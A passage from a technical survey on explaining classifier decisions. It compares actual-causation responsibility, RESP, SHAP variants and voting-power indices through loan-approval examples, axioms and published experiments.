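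PCI can also handle outcomes other than yes or no. In a simulated epidemic, the but-for test could not separate the effects of a lockdown and of masks on an excessive peak in infections. PCI gave the lockdown about twice the responsibility, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. On a property valuation model in commercial use, PCI spread responsibility over many variables, while SHAP concentrated it on a few. Nobody knows the correct ranking for that model, so the test shows only that the calculation is feasible.

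The method has two main limits. First, it needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise, and models that fit the same data equally well can produce different simulations. Causal Shapley values need only a causal ordering and data. Second, if only a rare witness set reveals a cause, random sampling may miss that set or draw it among so many sets with no effect that the cause is hard to detect. In the worst case, finding the cause by sampling takes as much computation as an exhaustive search.

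### Actual causes for neural networks

Strobel and colleagues make the exact search faster. They combine a neural network with structural equations for its inputs, all of which are yes-or-no features. Their algorithm finds every minimal actual cause under Halpern's modified definition.

One example is a network that rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither a high income nor a negative cash flow. If the features are independent, no single change lowers the rating enough, but any two of income, expenses and exposure together form a cause. With the structural equations, income is a cause by itself, because for this applicant a high income would also remove the high expenses. The only other cause is the pair of expenses and exposure, with cash flow held at its actual value.

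To test a possible cause, the algorithm changes its features and either holds each other feature at its actual value or lets it follow its equation. Trying every combination of these choices would take too long, so the algorithm leaves many features undecided and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the bounds show that the outcome always stays the same, it discards the whole group of combinations. If they show that the outcome always changes, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it picks one undecided feature and recalculates the bounds for each of that feature's two options.

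Strobel and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial problems with a limit of three minutes each. It finished every problem with up to 28 features, whereas a search through every combination failed from 22 features onward. Whenever both methods finished, they found the same causes. About 69% of the completed problems had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation with a single cause would often have been incomplete.

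For each cause, the algorithm also finds the smallest set of features that must stay at their actual values, and uses it to calculate a degree of responsibility. In the example, the pair of expenses and exposure gets 1/2 because cash flow has to stay fixed. Chockler and Halpern's count, which ignores features held fixed in this way, would give the pair 1.

To measure the effect of the structural equations, Strobel and colleagues removed all links between the features and searched again. The second search returned 59% more causes but found only 33% of the true minimal ones. When they checked the returned causes against the original equations, 74% could change the outcome but included unnecessary features, and 5% could not change it.

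They also studied a network that selects households in the US food-assistance programme SNAP for a review of possible benefit errors. Under federal regulations, ten of its 20 inputs are determined by the other ten. For example, a household counts as having an elderly or disabled member if it has an elderly member or a disabled one. The households selected for review had 11 distinct combinations of inputs. The median number of causes was 23 with the equations and 50 without them, and 14.9% of the causes found without them were spurious.

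This is the best evidence that changing features independently can mislead, because the equations come from written rules rather than estimation. A household with an elderly member but no "elderly or disabled" member cannot exist. The case is still narrow. The equations leave out deductions and state waivers, and the network classified 62.8% of households correctly, compared with 60.3% for always giving the more common answer. Some of the causes also include a derived feature such as eligibility, which a caseworker could not change directly.

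### Auditing the classifier alone

Heskes and colleagues describe an argument by Dominik Janzing and co-authors that an auditor who only wants to know how a classifier responds to its inputs does not need a causal graph. The values entered into a program are distinct from the facts they represent. An auditor can enter "winter" and 35°C together, and changing the entry for the season does not change the entry for the temperature. Intervening on some entries therefore does not change the distribution of the others, and causal Shapley values reduce to marginal ones.

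This argument is convincing for the auditor's question. An auditor who asks whether the moving company's classifier uses gender should get a score of zero for gender. A causal Shapley value could be well above zero because gender is linked to lifting ability, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the program treats otherwise identical men and women differently. Frye and colleagues also distinguish their aim of including the causal structure of the data from the aim of explaining the prediction process alone.

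Heskes and colleagues reply that marginal scores capture only direct effects and so miss root causes. This omission matters to a regulator who asks why the company hires few women, because the answer involves the applicants as well as the program.

Alice's case requires a causal model for a different reason. "Failed check" is a step in the bank's procedure, and the explanation does not depend on any link between gender and credit in the population. An auditor with access to the bank's program can read the necessary equations from it instead of estimating them from applicant data.

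## Which replacement values count

Every score so far replaces some of the entity's values, so someone has to decide which replacements to allow and how likely each one is. Plain responsibility and the scores built from minimal sufficient sets allow any possible value, however rare. RESP and SHAP weight the replacements by a population distribution.

There are several candidates for that distribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all values as equally likely. A product distribution uses the frequency of each value in a dataset and treats the features as independent. If 60% of customers own a home and 30% have a degree, 18% of the simulated customers have both, whatever the true figure is.

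### A population that reverses the ranking

Suppose a bank accepts loan applicants who live in the country (x1) and have either a good credit score (x2) or a sufficient balance (x3). The rule is x1 and (x2 or x3), and the applicant meets all three conditions. Moving abroad would be enough for a rejection, so residence has responsibility 1. A bad credit score would change the decision only if the balance were also insufficient, and vice versa, so each has responsibility 1/2.

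If each condition is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability, RESP and SHAP give the same ranking as responsibility. Suppose instead that 99% of the bank's applicants live in the country, 10% have a good credit score, and 10% have a sufficient balance, again independently.

| Feature | Responsibility | RESP, equal probabilities | SHAP, equal probabilities | RESP, skewed population | SHAP, skewed population |
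|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 1 | 0.5 | 11/24 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Credit score | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1/12 | 0.45 | 0.402 |
| Balance | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1/12 | 0.45 | 0.402 |

In the skewed population, a random replacement for residence changes the acceptance to a refusal only 1% of the time. For the credit score, the contingency sets the balance to "no", after which 90% of replacement values lead to a refusal, so its responsibility is 0.9/2 = 0.45.

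SHAP reverses the order for a similar reason. Learning that the applicant lives in the country never raises the probability of acceptance by more than 0.01, since the bank could have assumed it. Learning the credit score raises that probability from 0.188 to 0.99 if nothing else is known, from 0.19 to 1 if only residence is known, and not at all once the balance is known. This gives the credit score a SHAP score of 0.8019/3 + 0.81/6 = 0.402.

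This can also happen in less extreme populations. If half of all applicants have a good credit score and half have a sufficient balance, RESP ranks residence last once more than 75% of applicants live in the country, while SHAP does so only above 87.5%. Between 75% and 87.5%, the two scores give opposite rankings for the same applicant, classifier and population.

### Is a common value a poor explanation?

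There is a good argument for ranking residence last. The bank refuses 81% of applicants, and almost 99% of those live in the country, so residence cannot explain why the bank accepted this applicant and refused them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the same principle with a simpler function, x1 + x2, where each feature is either 1 or 2. If x1 equals 2 with probability p and x2 with probability q, the Shapley scores for the input (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. The feature that is less often 2 scores higher, although the function treats both features identically. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this a defect. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its average contributes more to an unusual result, and one equal to its average contributes nothing.

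The opposite argument is that the applicant may want to know what the acceptance depends on. Residence is the only condition whose loss alone would end the acceptance, and it belongs to both minimal sufficient sets. A score of 0.007 would badly mislead an applicant who was planning to move abroad. The ranking would also change if the bank started advertising in other countries, even if its rule and this applicant's file stayed the same.

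How rare a value is can also depend on how the analyst records it. The 2025 paper *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* describes a 22-year-old in US census data whose age had a noticeable SHAP score. When ages were grouped into broad ranges, 22 was no longer an unusual value and the score became negligible.

Much of the disagreement arises because a feature can score low for two different reasons. Alice's place of birth scores low because almost every other birthplace would also have led to a refusal. Residence scores low because a random replacement is almost always the applicant's own value, which leaves the application unchanged. Drawing only values that differ from the applicant's own would separate the two cases. Residence would then score 1, since every such replacement ends the acceptance, while Alice's place of birth would still score close to zero. With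 yes-or-no features, this version of RESP is the same as plain responsibility, so a value's rarity would matter only among the alternatives. This version seems better for an applicant who asks what the decision depended on, while the usual one suits an applicant who asks what set the application apart from others.

### Why RESP fails on the raw data

A product distribution can produce customers who could not exist, because it ignores all correlations. The empirical distribution avoids this by using the rows of a dataset as the whole population, each with its observed frequency. But it assigns probability zero to any combination of values missing from the dataset.

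This makes the empirical distribution almost useless for RESP. To get a nonzero score without a contingency, a feature needs a row that matches the entity on every other feature and has a different outcome. With a contingency set of size c, some row must still match the entity on all but c + 1 features. Bertossi and colleagues prove that such rows are very unlikely to exist. Let N be the number of rows and |Dⱼ| the number of values of feature j. For an entity chosen at random from all possible combinations, the probability that any feature has a nonzero score with a contingency set of at most c features is no more than

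N × (1 + Σ|Dⱼ|)^(c+1) / Π|Dⱼ|.

The proof starts with one row and one set of features on which the entity may differ from it. The chance that the entity matches the row on all the other features is 1 divided by the number of combinations those features can take. Adding up these chances over all sets of at most c + 1 features and all N rows gives the bound.

Bertossi and colleagues apply the bound to 30 features with 10 values each, 10,000 rows and contingency sets of up to eight features. This gives 10⁴ × 301⁹ / 10³⁰, or about 2 in 10,000. The paper prints 2 in 100,000, which is ten times too small.

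The slip does not affect the conclusion, because the bound is very loose. About 5.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations differ from a given row on at most nine features. Multiplying by 10,000 rows and dividing by the 10³⁰ possible combinations gives a probability of at most 6 in 100 billion. If the rows were spread evenly over the possible combinations, the closest one would typically match the entity on only about 11 of the 30 features.

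However, real applicants' features are correlated, so they resemble earlier customers much more than the random combinations assumed in the theorem do. The problem is therefore less severe in practice than these numbers indicate, but it is still serious for datasets with many detailed features.

Bertossi and colleagues therefore used the product distribution for RESP in their experiments. They used the empirical distribution for SHAP, which is hard to compute exactly on a product distribution for some classifiers. Any difference they found between the two rankings could come from the distributions as well as the scores.

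SHAP has its own difficulty with raw data, where it can give every feature the same score regardless of what the classifier does. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an entity in the dataset that shares no feature value with any other, as can easily happen with precise measurements. Fixing any one feature then leaves only that entity. In each ordering, the first feature therefore gets the whole difference from the baseline, and since each feature comes first equally often, they all tie.

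An experiment with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, confirmed this. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

### Conditional and marginal expectations

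These failures come from combining sparse data with a particular way of filling in missing features. For a coalition S, there are two common choices:

- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Average the outcome over the people who share the entity's values on S.
- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Take everyone in the population, overwrite their values on S with the entity's, and average the resulting outcomes.

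Both formulas subtract the same baseline. The two choices agree when the features are independent, that is, under a product distribution. When the features are correlated, the choice can determine whether a feature that the classifier never uses gets any credit.

Janzing and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features that are always equal, each "yes" half the time. In loan terms, a bank looks only at credit scores and accepts anyone with a good one, and the applicants with good credit are the same ones who own a home. Under conditional expectations, learning either fact raises the probability of acceptance from 1/2 to 1, so an accepted applicant's credit score and home ownership get 1/4 each. Under marginal expectations, the credit score gets 1/2 and home ownership gets 0.

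The marginal method differs from a product distribution because it keeps the correlations among the features that remain open. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with two features that always have equal values and a rule that requires both. Half the population meets the rule, so the marginal scores of an accepted entity sum to 1/2. A product distribution would treat the two features as independent, which would lower the acceptance rate to 1/4 and raise the sum to 3/4.

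### The case for each

Janzing and colleagues also argue for marginal over conditional expectations when auditing a program, because changing one input leaves the others unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that scores based on conditional expectations can make a classifier seem to rely on a forbidden feature.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional method unsound. He shows that, for two correlated features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal models, one in which the first feature affects the second and one in which the reverse is true. The data support neither model, so the method in effect treats correlation as causation.

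The main objection to marginal expectations is that they require the classifier to label impossible inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of people under 16 who hold a driver's licence. A classifier that never saw such people in training may label them almost arbitrarily, and those labels affect the scores of real applicants. He considers this a practical problem that better models and data can partly solve. But it is still a serious problem for an applicant, whose feature ranking could depend on how the bank would treat people who cannot exist.

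Experiments have not settled whether marginal or conditional expectations are better. Janzing and colleagues tested both on linear functions and found smaller errors with marginal expectations. But they defined the correct answer for each feature as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The marginal score for a linear function is exactly this product, so the conditional method could not have had smaller errors.

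Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they offer one experiment for each side. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features and set them to the population average one by one, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was partly guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they measured. It also reflects what an applicant would want, since changing a feature that the model does not use cannot lower the predicted risk.

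The second experiment used simulated patient responses to a drug, each calculated as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, out of 1,000 with real measurements, plus random noise. The model fitted to these responses was of a type that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at every position, because it gave credit to genes that the model left out but that were correlated with genes it used. A biologist wants to find those 40 genes and uses the model only for that purpose.

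An applicant is asking about the bank's classifier, so marginal expectations are the better default for ranking the features behind one decision. Conditional scores are useful instead for checking whether a classifier relies on stand-ins for a feature its developers removed.

The baseline method of Sundararajan and Najmi takes all replacement values from one reference entity, so it needs no distribution. For the applicant who meets all three conditions, residence scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each if the reference meets none of them. If the reference lives in the country but has poor credit and a low balance, residence scores 0 and the others score 1/2 each. Changing the reference reverses the ranking, just as changing the population did, but a reference is easier to state and to challenge than a population. A bank can also choose a reference that shares the applicant's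 age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

### When the population is known only roughly

An analyst who has chosen a type of distribution still has to estimate its probabilities from limited data. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) replaces each estimate with a range and finds every SHAP score that the ranges allow. It assumes yes-or-no features and a product distribution.

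The method relies on the form of the SHAP score. With pᵢ as the probability that feature i is "yes", the scores for the applicant who meets all three conditions are

- residence: (1 − p₁)(2 + p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃)/3
- credit score and balance, each: (1 + 2p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)/6.

If all but one of the probabilities are fixed, each formula is a straight line in the remaining one. A line segment has its highest and lowest values at its ends, so the extreme scores occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n features, there are at most 2ⁿ such combinations to check. This quickly becomes impractical as n grows, and no fast general method is likely to exist.

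If the analyst knows only that between 80% and 95% of applicants live in the country, and that p₂ and p₃ are 1/2, then the score for residence lies between 0.046 and 0.183, and the score for credit between 0.108 and 0.121. Residence ranks first at one end of the 80% to 95% range and last at the other.

Two features' intervals can overlap even when their order is certain, because the features may reach their extremes under different distributions. Cifuentes and colleagues therefore look at the difference between the two scores, which also has its extremes at the corners. If the difference is not negative at any corner, the first feature dominates the second, meaning it scores at least as high under every distribution in the range.

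The experiments tested the method on 20 entities from a dataset of 20,640 California housing records, using a decision tree with eight features. The range for each probability was the median estimate from five samples of the data, plus or minus one standard deviation. For one entity, with samples of 0.4% of the data, median income and closeness to the ocean were certain to be the top two features, but their order was uncertain because income ranked higher at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean was always first. At 0.4%, the interval for housing age overlapped those of three other features, but housing age still dominated all three.

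With samples of 6.4% of the data, the top three features still depended on the distribution for four of the 20 entities. The full ranking depended on it for ten entities even at 12.8%, when the five samples together could cover more than half the data. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the ranges reflect only sampling error and the method assumes independence between features such as longitude and latitude, which are plainly correlated in California. Cifuentes and colleagues leave dependent features to future work.

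### Rankings that stay stable

Most SHAP software fills in missing features from a small background sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same decisions repeatedly, with a new sample of 100 rows each time. In one case, a classifier confidently gave a loan applicant an adverse credit rating. The first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The second ranked three different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history. The new background rows may not account for the whole difference, because the software also samples coalitions and the experiment did not fully control that step.

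Summarising the training data by a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree more closely, but the scores sometimes differed sharply from those based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues explain that a different background dataset defines a different Shapley value, so a ranking can be stable and still describe the wrong population.

A more cautious approach is to report only the parts of a ranking that hold throughout. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, do this for decision trees and forests. They keep the background distribution fixed and instead vary the probabilities that the tree predicts, by adding a few imaginary people with unknown labels to the training data. For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, adding two such people gave these ranges for the size of each score:

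| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.122 | 0.135 |
| Age | 0.053 | 0.073 |

The first two intervals overlap, but both lie well above the third. Zhu and colleagues therefore put glucose and body mass index together in a top tier, with age below them. Tiers would also suit an uncertain population, since the corner test of Cifuentes and colleagues also orders the features one pair at a time. If between 90% and 99% of the bank's applicants live in the country, and p₂ and p₃ are still 1/2, the credit score and balance form the top tier under SHAP, with residence below them. If the range is 80% to 95%, all three features belong in one tier.

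Rankings can still be unstable when the population is fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same breast cancer data and compared their SHAP rankings. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, but it matters less to a loan applicant, because one particular classifier decided their application.

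## Which properties a ranking score should have

Changing the population can reverse a ranking, and so can changing the score. The table below gives twelve scores for the applicant who meets all four conditions of the original loan rule, under which the bank accepts if (A and P) or C or B. For the scores that need a population, each condition is independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability.

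| Score | C and B, each | A and P, each | Sum | C's score ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTER | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| RESP | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| SHAP | 13/192 | 5/192 | 3/16 | 2.6 |
| Banzhaf value of the expected output | 7/128 | 3/128 | 5/32 | 2.3 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1 | 5 |
| Banzhaf score | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
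| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 2 |
| AxFi | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 2 |

Eight ranking scores put the credit score and the balance first, three rank all four features equally, and COUNTER gives every feature zero. Because the conditions are independent here, causal and asymmetric Shapley values equal the SHAP scores as long as the analyst imposes no causal order.

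Researchers compare scores by proposing general properties that a reasonable score should have and proving which scores have them, because the results for one applicant cannot show which score is best.

### Six properties

- **Known total.** The scores sum to a quantity with its own meaning, such as 1 or the number of minimal sufficient sets.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features throughout the classifier, the entity and the population changes nothing, the two features score the same.
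- **Null features.** A feature scores zero if the classifier never uses it for any input.
- **Irrelevant features.** A feature scores zero if it is irrelevant for this entity.
- **Additivity.** This is Shapley's axiom, applied to the quantity being explained.
- **Sign.** A feature scores above zero if changing it alone can alter the outcome, and exactly zero otherwise.

| Score | Known total | Symmetry | Null features | Irrelevant features | Additivity | Sign |
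|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTER | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Responsibility | no | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| RESP | no | yes | yes | no | no | partly |
| SHAP | f(x) − E[f(y)] | yes | depends | no | yes | no |
| Banzhaf value of the expected output | no | yes | depends | no | yes | no |
| Shapley-Shubik | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Banzhaf score | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
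| Holler-Packel | sizes of the minimal sufficient sets, added up | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Deegan-Packel | number of minimal sufficient sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Responsibility index | no | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Coverage | no | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
| AxFi | average weight of the minimal change sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |

"Partly" means that every counterfactual cause scores above zero, but so do some other features. "Depends" means that the answer depends on how the score fills in missing features. Marginal expectations always give an unused feature a score of zero, but conditional expectations, causal Shapley values and asymmetric Shapley values may not. Asymmetric values also lack symmetry.

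The loan applicant's Banzhaf scores sum to 1 only by coincidence. If a rule requires three conditions and an applicant meets them all, each condition scores 1/4, so the scores sum to 3/4.

Additivity fails for scores that take a maximum. Suppose feature 1 belongs to the minimal sufficient sets {1,2} and {1,3}. Each set alone gives it a responsibility index of 1/2, and the two together also give it 1/2, whereas additivity would require 1. The single-feature counterexample that Létoffé and colleagues suggest does not work, because a maximum over one set is additive. Responsibility and RESP also take a maximum, so they fail too. Coverage fails because inputs that match two sets count only once.

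Biradar and colleagues prove that the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and responsibility indices all satisfy symmetry, while Létoffé and colleagues list all three as failing it. These results are compatible because they concern different versions of symmetry. Biradar and colleagues require only that renaming the features leave the scores unchanged. Létoffé and colleagues turn each index into a formula that accepts any characteristic function, then choose a function that treats two features alike even though only one of them belongs to a minimal sufficient set. With the usual characteristic functions, features that play the same role always get equal scores.

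### Success and counterfactuality

Naudot and colleagues add two principles from research on explanation. A score has *success* if, in every game where some coalition has nonzero worth, at least one player gets a nonzero score. It has *counterfactuality* if each player's score is positive when removing that player from the full coalition lowers the worth, zero when it leaves the worth unchanged, and negative when it raises the worth. The sign property above is counterfactuality applied to the expected output.

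COUNTER does not satisfy the success property, as the loan applicant example shows. The Shapley value also fails to satisfy it in some games. In one of Naudot and colleagues' examples, the coalitions {1} and {2,3} are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Player 1 adds 1 when joining first and subtracts 1 when joining last, and all three players have a Shapley value of zero.

This cannot happen to SHAP scores if the explained outcome is 1, because their sum is then positive unless every entity gets the same outcome. It can happen to Banzhaf values. Suppose a classifier has four yes-or-no features, and an entity's outcome changes if exactly one feature changes but not if more do. With uniform probabilities, a feature contributes −1/8, −1/8, 0 and 1/2 to coalitions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 others. SHAP averages these to 1/16. The Banzhaf value weights them by 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives zero for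 all four features, although each is a counterfactual cause.

Naudot and colleagues prove that the Shapley and Banzhaf values have the success property in every monotone game, where adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. The sufficiency game is monotone, so the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores always have this property. Counterfactuality requires the stronger condition that every added player raises the coalition's worth.

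No single change affects the loan applicant's acceptance, so any score with the sign property must give all four features zero. This example shows that no score can combine the sign property with success, or with a total that is positive whenever the outcome could have been different. Scores that use contingencies or coalitions give up the sign property so that they can assign nonzero values to the features of such applicants. At best they satisfy it "partly", and only SHAP and the Banzhaf value of the expected output do worse.

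Naudot and colleagues recommend the counterfactual index for direct decisions about individual features, and Shapley or Banzhaf values for a broader picture of how features contribute. When an applicant has several grounds for acceptance, only the Shapley or Banzhaf values are informative.

### Axioms that single out three indices

Biradar and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start from a list of properties and prove that only one index has them all. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel share three axioms:

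- **Symmetry.**
- **Null feature.** In their usage, this means zero for any feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set.
- **Minimal monotonicity.** Compare a feature across two cases, each consisting of a classifier and an entity. If every minimal sufficient set that contains the feature in one case also appears in the other, the feature's score in the other case must be at least as high. If the sets are the same in both, so are the scores.

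Also requiring the scores to sum to a specific total leaves only one possible index. This is the Deegan-Packel index if the total is the number of minimal sufficient sets, and the Holler-Packel index if it is the combined size of those sets.

The loan example shows how the proof works. Age belongs only to {A,P}. In a second case, where {A,P} is the only minimal sufficient set, the credit score and the balance get zero, and age and purpose split the total equally. That total is 1 for Deegan-Packel, so each gets 1/2, and 2 for Holler-Packel, so each gets 1. By minimal monotonicity, age must have the same score for the original applicant. The general proof repeats this step for cases with more and more sets. A feature that belongs to only some of the sets has the same score as in a case with fewer sets. Features that belong to all of them are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

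The responsibility index needs a different set of axioms, though it keeps symmetry and the null feature axiom. If a feature's only minimal sufficient set is the feature alone, it must score 1. If its smallest such set is no larger in one case than in another, it must score at least as high in the first case. The last axiom, contraction, limits how much features can gain by merging into one.

These theorems clarify the choice between the indices but do not settle it. The total for Holler-Packel is the sum of the Holler-Packel scores, so requiring that total nearly assumes the answer. A total of one point per minimal sufficient set sounds more natural, but the applicant's question does not require it.

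Monotonicity across cases matters most to a developer who compares two classifiers. In an example from Biradar and colleagues, a bank refuses a real-estate loan to a 22-year-old with no credit score and a balance of 50,000. The minimal sufficient sets for the refusal are {age, credit}, {age, balance} and {balance, credit, purpose}. Under a simpler rule that also refuses this applicant, only the first two sets remain. The balance's Holler-Packel index falls from 2 to 1 and its Deegan-Packel index from 5/6 to 1/2, while its responsibility index stays at 1/2.

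### Why the total cannot always be 1

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score satisfies symmetry, the null feature axiom and minimal monotonicity while always summing to 1. Two cases with four features are enough:

1. If {1,2} is the only minimal sufficient set, features 3 and 4 get zero, so features 1 and 2 get 1/2 each.
2. If the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {3,4}, features 1 and 2 belong to the same sets as before, so they still get 1/2 each.
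3. The same argument, starting from a case with only {3,4}, gives features 3 and 4 a score of 1/2 each.
4. The scores in the second case therefore sum to 2.

Shapley-Shubik scores always sum to 1, so they must break one of the axioms. They give each feature 1/4 in the second case, which breaks minimal monotonicity. Létoffé and colleagues list Shapley-Shubik as satisfying minimal monotonicity, but they define it differently. Their version compares two features of the same entity and requires that feature i not score higher than feature j if every minimal sufficient set that contains i also contains j. Scores that sum to 1 can satisfy this version.

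In practice, the choice is between scores that are shares of a whole and scores that do not depend on an applicant's other grounds for acceptance. Ranking the features for one applicant requires neither property.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

Under the rule x1 or x2, the entity (1, 0) has outcome 1 because x1 is 1. The only minimal sufficient set is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant. With uniform probabilities, the probability of outcome 1 is 3/4 before either value is known. Learning that x2 is 0 lowers it to 1/2 if x1 is still unknown, and has no effect otherwise. The SHAP score of x2 is the average of these two changes, −1/4 and 0, which is −1/8, while x1 scores 3/8.

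By Shapley's uniqueness theorem, any score that satisfies his four axioms for the expected output must also give the irrelevant feature x2 a score of −1/8. No such score can therefore give zero to every irrelevant feature.

An irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. This is a more serious problem than a small score for the least important feature, which might do little harm. Suppose a bank requires good credit or a guarantor, and also a sufficient balance or a steady job. An applicant has good credit, a sufficient balance and a steady job, but no guarantor. The minimal sufficient sets for the acceptance are {credit, balance} and {credit, job}.

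| Feature | SHAP | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 67/192 | 2/3 |
| Sufficient balance | 19/192 | 1/6 |
| Steady job | 19/192 | 1/6 |
| No guarantor | −21/192 | 0 |

By size, the missing guarantor ranks second, above two features that helped to secure the loan.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have published a series of such cases. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) ran the standard SHAP software on every possible input to six decision trees from that series. For 43 of the 112 inputs, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva had chosen these trees to demonstrate the problem, so the proportion does not indicate how common it is in practice.

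In the most extreme case that Létoffé and colleagues present, the only relevant feature gets zero. A model predicts a number from two yes-or-no features. If x1 is 1, the prediction is always 1. If x1 is 0, the prediction is 3/2 when x2 is 1 and −1/2 when x2 is 0. For the entity (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the prediction. But fixing x1 first raises the expected prediction from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it second lowers it from 5/4 to 1. The two effects cancel, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1/4. (Létoffé and colleagues treat predictions within 0.5 of each other as equal, which would strictly make 3/2 equal to 1. Any smaller tolerance gives their result.)

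### What the SHAP score is measuring

Defenders can reply that SHAP is meant for a different question, namely how knowing each feature's value changes the expected output. Naudot and colleagues argue that a power index explains something only if the game matches the question, so these failures come from the choice of characteristic function, not from the Shapley value. Before anything else is known about the applicant, the missing guarantor lowers the probability of acceptance from 9/16 to 3/8. Lacking a guarantor does make acceptance less likely in general, and this applicant was accepted despite lacking one.

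Critics such as Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero. SHAP scores are provably misleading in this sense in some cases, but the term obscures a separate disagreement about whether sufficiency is the right standard.

This is a good standard for the applicant's question. The missing guarantor contributed nothing to the acceptance, so a list of reasons that ranks it second is wrong. Showing the minus sign would correct the list in this case, but it would not help with the numerical model, where the irrelevant feature has a positive score and the relevant one has none.

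However, relevance itself can depend on a single strange input. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of 20 yes-or-no features, and the entity has "yes" for all of them. If the label changes for just one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, the one with "yes" for the first feature and "no" for the other 19, then the first feature guarantees the outcome only together with any one of the others, so all 20 are relevant. The responsibility index changes from 1 for the first feature and 0 for the rest to 1/2 for all of them. The Shapley-Shubik index changes much less, to 19/20 for the first feature and 1/380 for each of the others. The critics' standard is therefore safest in a score that also accounts for how often a feature is critical.

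### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the characteristic function, in two steps.

The first step is to replace the classifier's output with 1 if the outcome matches the entity's and 0 otherwise. A coalition's worth is then the probability of the entity's outcome, so the numbers used as labels don't affect the scores. Suppose a classifier has labels 0, 1 and 2, and its output is 1 if x1 is 1, and twice x2 otherwise. For the entity (1, 1) and a reference entity (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi's baseline method gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, although x1 alone guarantees the label. After the replacement, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

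Létoffé and colleagues made this change in the SHAP software, and the mismatches in the six trees fell from 43 to none. But the change makes no difference when there are only two labels and the entity's label is already 1. The score of −1/8 for x2 and the high rank of the missing guarantor both remain.

Their other step is to round the probability of the same outcome down, so that a coalition has value 1 if this probability is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. This produces the sufficiency game, so the corrected SHAP score is the Shapley-Shubik score. Létoffé and colleagues prove that this score is zero only for the irrelevant features, because a relevant feature is critical at least once, when it completes a minimal sufficient set that contains it.

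Rounding down gives a coalition that makes the outcome 99% certain no more value than the empty coalition, a problem that AxFi tries to reduce.

### Responsibility can have the same defect

The critics' objection to SHAP also applies to responsibility based on contingency sets. In the example of the bank that ignores balances, age is irrelevant for the applicant who is over 20 and has good credit but does not want the loan for education, yet age has responsibility 1/3. With uniform probabilities, the RESP score of age is 1/6.

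An irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one here as well. Suppose the bank also requires every applicant to pass at least one of four identity checks, and this applicant passes all four. Each check affects the decision only if the other three have failed, so it has responsibility 1/4 and ranks below age, even though it is relevant.

When all features are yes-or-no, only the original of the three Halpern-Pearl definitions has this defect. When features can take more than two values, the updated definition has it too, as in the example of the lamp with three switches, and only the modified definition excludes every irrelevant feature. Analysts who want irrelevant features to have zero responsibility should therefore calculate responsibility from the smallest minimal change set.

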